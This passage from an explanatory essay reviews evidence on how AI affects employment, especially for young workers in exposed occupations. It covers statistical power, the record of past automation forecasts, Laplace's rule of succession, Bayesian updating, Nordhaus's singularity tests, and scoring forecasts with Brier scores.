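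Education is the bigger problem, since adjusting for it halves the estimate. Pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have left recent graduates less skilled, which would hurt them in exposed occupations even without AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They can't easily separate these two explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

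They answer the timing objection with a longer series. Exposed young workers gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Only the first 13 points of that fall can be a return to normal, and that return was complete by November 2022. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. They also address the problem of people ageing out of the group. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, who enter exposed and less exposed jobs at more similar ages.

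The paper's best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

It is less clear whether the result holds for the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with a range from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. In the ADP data it was 13.2 points over the same years. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did much better in the survey. Part of the difference may come from a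 change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside ADP's sample, which contains few small firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap.

### Denmark

Most of these studies infer AI use from a person's occupation. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use directly. They ran the surveys in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. Chatbots were widely used and saved people about 3 percent of their working time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of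 the occupations, and their margins of error ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

That result is much more precise than any of the American ones, but it covers a different situation. The surveys ended in 2024, when chatbots answered questions and drafted text but could rarely finish a day's work alone. They also mainly concern people who already had jobs, whereas in the American data the people most affected have yet to be hired. And if AI leads every firm in an occupation to hire less, comparing users with non-users won't show the decline.

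### How large an effect must be before a survey finds it

When researchers find "no significant effect", they mean that their estimate was close enough to zero to be due to chance. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 people in each of two periods, and unemployment is 6 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the estimated change would typically vary by chance, is:

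√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.75 percentage points

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.5 points. A real rise of 1.5 points would be statistically significant only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below the real value by chance. To be detected 80 percent of the time, the usual standard for statistical power, a rise must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.1 points. Unemployment would have to rise from 6 percent to more than 8 percent.

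| Design | Margin of error | Rise found 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people in each period | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| The same, minus the change in an equally large comparison group | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 35,000 people in each period, no comparison group | 0.35 points | 0.5 points |

The comparison group makes the estimate fairer but less precise, because the change in that group is also uncertain. Even without that group, the survey of 2,000 would detect a real one-point rise only about one time in four. An estimate would have to be at least 1.5 points to be statistically significant, which would overstate the real rise by half or more. Small studies therefore tend to miss modest effects or overstate them.

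The real studies have similar limits. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it found tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. According to *Labor market impacts*, an unofficial web version of the report, the method could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point relative to unexposed workers. A doubling of unemployment from 3 to 6 percent in the most exposed quarter would therefore be obvious. But a half-point rise could go unnoticed, and if that quarter contains about 42 million people, such a rise would leave 210,000 more of them without work.

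Brynjolfsson and colleagues have far more data, but they compare about 600 occupations, whose employment changes for many reasons. A gap would have to be about 10 points for them to detect it 80 percent of the time without adjustments, and about 15 points with the adjustment for education. Their adjusted estimate, a fall of 9.1 points, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its range runs from a fall of 19.5 points to a rise of 1.3. Because that range includes both zero and large falls, optimists misuse the estimate when they call it "no effect", as do pessimists when they ignore its margin of error.

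### How studies can disagree and both be right

| Study | People studied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaymak | Workers in more and less exposed occupations | Unemployment | Rose more in exposed occupations |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates in all subjects | Unemployment | No significant rise |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates in the most exposed subjects | Employment and earnings | Both fell |
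| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time workers at ADP's client firms | Employment and base pay | Employment fell for the young in exposed jobs; little change in pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations | Pay and hours | No significant effect |

Studies explain the fall in young people's employment differently, possibly because they count different people. In January 2026, the Dallas Fed reported that their employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen mainly because fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, rather than because of low job-finding rates among the unemployed. Kaymak, however, blames slower job finding. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so comparisons of unemployment by occupation leave out graduates who have never worked. The Dallas Fed's result is largely about such newcomers, while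 Kaymak's is about people looking for a new job. Layoffs may also matter more in some places. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), follows unemployment insurance claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

Effects on pay can also differ from effects on employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023. This is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result, though employers could respond to AI through either pay or employment. Oddly, the largest effect, 24.3 percent, was among service workers, and top earners showed none,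 although people use AI heavily in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so the end of that boom may explain part of the result.

A study's dates matter because AI and its use have changed quickly. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms in a May 2026 survey said they used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. A study that ends in 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to 2026, even if it is accurate for 2024. The starting date also matters, since a comparison that begins during the pandemic hiring boom will show a larger fall than one that begins in 2019.

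Different exposure scores can also divide the same data into different groups. Borovičková and Macaluso used a score from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the occupations they call highly exposed may have little use for a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to their main score, and each time they found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent, so their result probably doesn't depend on one way of scoring.

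### Reading too much into the data

Some optimists treat the failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. In August 2025, *AI and Jobs*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, observed that highly exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force and wrote that "the disruptive effect of AI fails to appear". But this test could not have detected a fall in hiring, because someone who never gets a first job can't leave it. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang of Nvidia as calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Their own finding supports only the much narrower claim that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise detectably in one summer.

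As with the travel agents, a large loss for a small group barely shows in national figures. Young workers are less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11 percent fall in that group's employment is only about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. According to Fort Worth Inc., the Dallas Fed similarly calculated that the fall in young people's employment would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, even if the whole fall had turned into unemployment.

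Pessimists often draw broad conclusions from narrow evidence. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026), an October 2026 article on the finance site 24/7 Wall St., claimed in its headline that this was happening in 5 of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. The source was the Fed's field report, which collects accounts from local businesses and other contacts. A handful of employers can put a district on such a list, so the number of districts doesn't show how many jobs are gone. Ehsan writes that the change had not yet appeared in the jobs data.

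Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most. But output per worker can rise just because a firm has fewer workers. If ten people write 100 reports, and after one is dismissed the other nine write 95, productivity has risen by almost 6 percent even though the firm produces less. The firm could equally have dismissed that person because AI replaced them or because it was cutting costs after hiring too many people.

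A fall in employment in a single occupation proves even less. In the ADP data, young workers' employment rose in only about 30 percent of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60 percent of the least exposed fifth. Because both groups include occupations where it rose and others where it didn't, people on either side of the debate can find one that supports their view, as they could with older technologies. The difference between 30 and 60 percent is evidence that exposed occupations are doing worse, which no single occupation can show.

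## Turning the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

The employment data stop in 2026, but someone choosing a career today needs a forecast for 2035. People usually start from the record of past forecasts. Several of the famous ones did not predict that machines would leave everyone without work, although people remember the record as a long series of failed predictions of total job loss.

### What earlier forecasters predicted

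In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and never predicted permanent joblessness. He expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times as high a century later, which takes growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He also suggested that people could share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. A 2014 article on the commentary site Project Syndicate noted that developed countries were already about as rich as Keynes had expected, but that most workers still worked about 40 hours a week. He was therefore roughly right about income but wrong about leisure.

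The mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted mass unemployment. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) quotes his warning that automatic machines would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a similar warning. The committee expected productivity to rise faster and saw no prospect of a substantial fall in Black unemployment. It also predicted that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread through services as many experts anticipated. Over the next five years, private employers added more than nine million jobs, and the unemployment rate for Black and other non-white workers fell from 9.6 to 6.4 percent.

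The committee had relied on short and unusual periods. Its evidence of faster productivity growth was three good years, 1961 to 1963. Its evidence that private job creation had nearly stopped came from 1957 to 1962, which included two recessions.

The sociologist Daniel Bell answered the committee in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should have been rising unusually fast, but in manufacturing it had risen by only 2.5 percent a year since the war. Bell blamed unemployment on weak demand, and quoted an economist who asked whether anyone thought unemployment would last through another war like Korea. By 1969, with the Vietnam War at its height, unemployment was 3.5 percent. The committee could reply that it had always said military spending was propping up employment, but the extra spending would not have required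 so many workers if machines had made them unnecessary.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The American Interest dates the sentence to 1956, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a page on a site that collects AI predictions, traces it to a 1965 book. He was badly wrong about the machines on either date, but he did not predict unemployment. Bell reported in The New York Review of Books that Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Simon expected comparative advantage to keep people in work even if computers were faster at everything.

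According to *Automation Anxiety* (2013), he also expected the average American family to earn $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after the year 2000. That is about $150,000 in 2000 dollars, more than twice the actual figure. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, objected that people would run out of things to buy as incomes kept doubling. His objection remains untested because incomes never grew that fast.

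Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) predicted that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and raise unemployment worldwide. American unemployment then fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4 percent in 2000. Rifkin's warning about factory work was more accurate. American manufacturing lost more than five million jobs in the following decade, though imports caused some of those losses.

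In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers had judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. Accountants scored 94 percent, which is the estimated probability that computers could do the job, not the share of accountants who would lose theirs. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Employment growth since 2013 therefore doesn't refute their estimate, though it does count against the many people who said that half of all jobs would disappear.

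In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. He also advised people to stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice, which depended on many other things.

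The advice was bad. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that their employment will grow faster than the average for all occupations. A trainee doctor writing in the New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. But radiologists' high pay doesn't show whether AI can read a scan better than they can, because cheaper readings could lead doctors to order more scans.

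### Optimists who were wrong

In the 1990s many economists expected workers who lost their jobs to imports to find new ones within a few years. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2016 that in the American areas most exposed to Chinese competition, pay and labor-force participation stayed low for at least a decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also forecast far too many bank teller jobs.

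Bell himself made an optimistic mistake. In November 1965 he wrote that full employment was "no problem, without war, in any modern economy" whose government was willing to use its powers to tax and spend. He gave West Germany, France and England as examples. American unemployment averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, and France and Britain had years of high unemployment in the 1980s. Automation was not the main cause, but that would not have helped a worker who had relied on Bell's forecast. His claim is hard to disprove because Bell could still blame governments for not trying hard enough.

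### What the record is worth

According to Roytburg, Robert Shiller argues that in each past scare, people feared more displacement than actually occurred. That fairly describes national employment, but not what happened to hand spinners or to people already working as telephone operators. The famous forecasts are also a poor sample, because people remember predictions that failed spectacularly and forget dull ones that came true, such as that tractors would reduce the number of farm workers.

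Alarm about automation seems to recur regularly. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias describes a boom in such alarm every few decades for centuries, and a commenter puts it at one every ten years, usually when unemployment is high. If people raise the alarm whatever machines can do, a new alarm is weak evidence either way about whether jobs are in danger. But the present alarm grew while American unemployment was only a little above 4 percent, so a weak economy can't explain it as easily as it explains the alarms of the 1930s and early 1960s.

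The biggest limitation is that the machines often fell short of what forecasters expected. Simon's twenty years ended without a machine that could do every human job, so we can't tell from that period whether people would still have work if such a machine existed. His record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a missed date can also mean the forecast was early. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and his colleague Allen Newell expected extreme changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion, which took 40 years.

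### How the choice of past cases changes the odds

Forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. Suppose someone counts textile machinery, railways, electricity, the petrol engine and computers as five waves of technology, and judges that none caused lasting mass unemployment. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such streaks:

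chance that the next case is harmless = (harmless cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

After five harmless waves, the rule gives a 6/7, or 86 percent, chance that the next wave will be harmless. It assumes that every wave has the same unknown chance *p* of being harmless, and that before any evidence, all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Five harmless waves weight each value by *p*⁵, which makes high values more likely. The average of *p* is then (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7.

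The chance that several waves in a row will be harmless is lower. After *n* harmless waves and no harmful ones, the chance that the next *m* are all harmless is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next five waves, the probability is 6/11, or 55 percent. For the next 50 it is 11 percent, and it falls towards zero as *m* grows. So a record that makes the next wave look fairly safe gives almost no support to the claim that people will always have work.

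The answer also depends on how one counts:

| Past cases | Harmless | Chance that the next is harmless | Chance that the next five are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five waves | 5 of 5 | 86% | 55% |
| The same, with textile machinery counted as harmful | 4 of 5 | 71% | 27% |
| One long wave of mechanisation since 1770 | 1 of 1 | 67% | 29% |
| 25 decades | 25 of 25 | 96% | 84% |
| Horses replaced by engines | 0 of 1 | 33% | 5% |

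Dividing the same history into decades makes the forecast look safer only because it then covers a shorter period. If each wave lasted about 50 years, forecasts for the next wave and for the next five decades cover the same length of time and nearly agree (86 and 84 percent). The important choice is which cases resemble AI. An optimist who picks five waves and a pessimist who picks the horse can both do the arithmetic correctly and still get different forecasts.

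Laplace's rule also assumes that each case has a clear outcome and that the waves are alike. If AI can learn the new jobs as well as the old ones, it may not have the same *p* as the tractor. The rule assigns "always" zero probability because it starts by treating a *p* of exactly 1 as one value among infinitely many. Someone who started instead with a 50% chance that some economic law guarantees work for people would raise that to 6/7 after five harmless waves, and "always" would be at least that likely. But the initial 50% has to come from theory, and Korinek argues that no such law exists.

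### How much one study should change a forecast

Say that after considering several reference classes, a reader is 70 percent sure that no mass displacement is coming. A new study then finds no effect of AI on employment. How much this should reassure the reader depends on how likely the result was in either case. If no displacement is coming, such a study might find nothing 95 percent of the time. If displacement is coming, it might still find nothing 80 percent of the time, because the losses haven't started or the sample is too small. The new probability is:

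(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.73

This result justifies raising the probability from 70 to about 73 percent. Five such results would justify about 85 percent if they were independent, but studies of the same labour market in the same years miss many of the same things, so together they justify a smaller increase.

A study that did find an effect would matter much more. On the same assumptions, that finding had a 5 percent chance of appearing if no displacement was coming and a 20 percent chance if it was, so the reader should lower the probability of no displacement from 70 to 37 percent. A drop that large is justified only if false alarms are rare. If the end of the pandemic hiring boom could produce the same finding 15 percent of the time without any displacement, the probability should fall only to 64 percent. Anyone who would welcome the reassuring study but dismiss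 the alarming one should write these percentages down before either is published.

### Signs to watch for

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus proposed signs that would show whether machines were replacing labour fast enough to make growth accelerate without limit. He reasoned that this could happen if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, meaning that a 1 percent change in their relative cost leads firms to change their ratio of capital to labour by more than 1 percent. As computing gets cheaper, its share of income would then rise until growth depended almost entirely on machines that help to make more machines.

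| Test | Nordhaus's result | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Unclear | No timely estimate |
| Productivity growth rising | No | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, slowly | Labour's share at a record low, but see below |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked, as the expected direction is unclear |
| Computers and software a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
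| Large productivity gains missing from official statistics | No | No regular estimate |

At the pace Nordhaus measured, capital's share would not reach 80 percent, roughly where growth takes off in his model, until about 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of these tests and several other indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as at least mild if it lies in the top fifth of the range that pre-2020 data would predict, so chance alone would put two or three of the 12 there. Six reached that level, but three of them measure software or computing equipment and tend to move together. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in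 business assets, were rising long before ChatGPT.

#### Productivity

Productivity data put an upper limit on how much work AI could already have replaced, a point Bell recognized in 1965. If AI had taken over 10 percent of all working hours in two years while output stayed the same, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5.4 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the latest annual rise at 2.1 percent. Displaced workers who moved into less productive jobs could hide part of the gain, but replacement on that scale would be hard to miss.

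Productivity growth has nevertheless improved, from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the rise mainly to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Growth in working hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff, while six measures of AI exposure did not predict where the slowdown happened. This is good evidence against a large effect of AI by 2024, when the detailed industry figures end, but it can't rule out a large effect since then.

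#### Labour's share

Workers received 53 percent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This does not by itself show that machines are taking workers' income. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) points out that the official measure counts customs duties as part of output, though the money goes to the government. If a firm sells goods for $100 and pays $60 in wages, labour's share is 60 percent. If a new duty then raises the price to $105, the share falls to 57 percent even though wages and profits are unchanged. Joel Prakken found that, with such taxes removed, labour's share did not fall between ChatGPT's release and early 2026.

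Nordhaus's tests can show that machines are replacing labour quickly, but even a clear change in these indicators wouldn't settle the question about jobs, so a forecaster should combine them with a measure of employment or pay. In one of his simulations, capital ends up with nearly all income, yet wages rise faster and faster because total output grows so rapidly.

### Writing the forecast down

A forecast about jobs should state a probability, a date and a data source, and what evidence would change it. For example:

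> As of 5 December 2026, there is an 80 percent chance that at least 76 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have a job in 2035, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual average as first published. The chance falls to 60 percent if output per hour grows by more than 4 percent a year for three years while the share with a job declines.

The drop from 80 to 60 percent means the forecaster thinks this combination is about 2.7 times as likely if the forecast will fail as if it will come true. A forecaster who finds that ratio too high or too low should change the 60 percent.

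The words "as first published" matter because agencies revise their figures. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The Bureau's own figure rose from 2.1 to 2.3 percent in its November revision, which would have changed the score of a forecast of "more than 2.2 percent" from wrong to right.

Before settling on a probability, the forecaster should look for the strongest opposing case. An optimist might try to explain why people would still find work if machines could learn each new job as quickly as humans can, and a pessimist might try to explain why productivity is growing by only 2 percent a year. A forecaster who finds this hard should probably revise the estimate.

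### Brier scores

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probabilities:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Some forecasting sites add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the number. If the event above happens, these three forecasters score as follows:

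| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 80 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Claiming 95 percent to sound confident would worsen it to about 0.18, and claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.20.

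Forecasters who change their minds should be scored on their forecasts throughout the period, not only on the last one. Roytburg reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, predicted the automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months and later walked the timeline back. Suppose a forecaster gives such an event an 80 percent chance for the first half of the period and a 30 percent chance for the second, and it doesn't happen. The forecaster's average score is 0.365, where lower is better, while the last forecast alone would score 0.09.

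A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a careless forecaster will sometimes beat a careful one. Ten questions about AI and jobs may not be much better, since one recession could determine the answers to all of them. A better test is to ask new questions every year and compare the forecaster's scores with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that unemployment will not change.

### What bets reveal

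A bet makes people agree on terms and gives them a reason to remember what they said. But a bet at even odds, such as the $100 bet ITIF offered on white-collar employment in September 2027, shows only that each side thinks its chance of winning is above 50 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure should be willing to risk almost $9 to win $1.

The bet also has to test the claims in dispute. ITIF offered it to the investor Vinod Khosla, who had said that AI would be able to do 80 percent of any job within five years and that by 2040 people wouldn't need to work to survive. Khosla could lose the bet in 2027 and both predictions could still come true.

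A bet on mass unemployment can also overstate a worker's pessimism. A worker who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely might still bet on it because the winnings would arrive when the worker needed them, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Writing down a probability instead avoids this problem, but a worker loses no money by writing down an insincere one.

### Whether these habits make forecasts better

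The best evidence comes from tournaments that Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 political and economic events, and the researchers scored them with the Brier rule. Some volunteers, chosen at random, first took less than an hour of training, including how to look for reference classes and check for common biases. In each of the four years, their scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of untrained volunteers. The gain was modest, and because the training covered several techniques at once, it is hard to say which helped.

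Direct evidence also supports considering the opposing case. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. Asking people whether they would have judged the same study equally good or bad if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias, while asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. A reader can ask the same question about any study of AI and jobs.

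The evidence that betting helps is weaker. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, larger prizes for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when people could get clearer evidence by trying harder.

Most tournament questions closed within a year, so the volunteers soon learned how they had done. People forecasting 2035 must wait nine years to find out, and nobody has shown that an hour's training improves forecasts that far ahead. Forecasters can get some feedback sooner by adding questions that close each year, such as whether young workers' employment in exposed occupations will fall further behind. Doing well on these yearly questions would show that they understand the labour market of the next few years, but not that they can foresee what happens once machines can do most jobs.
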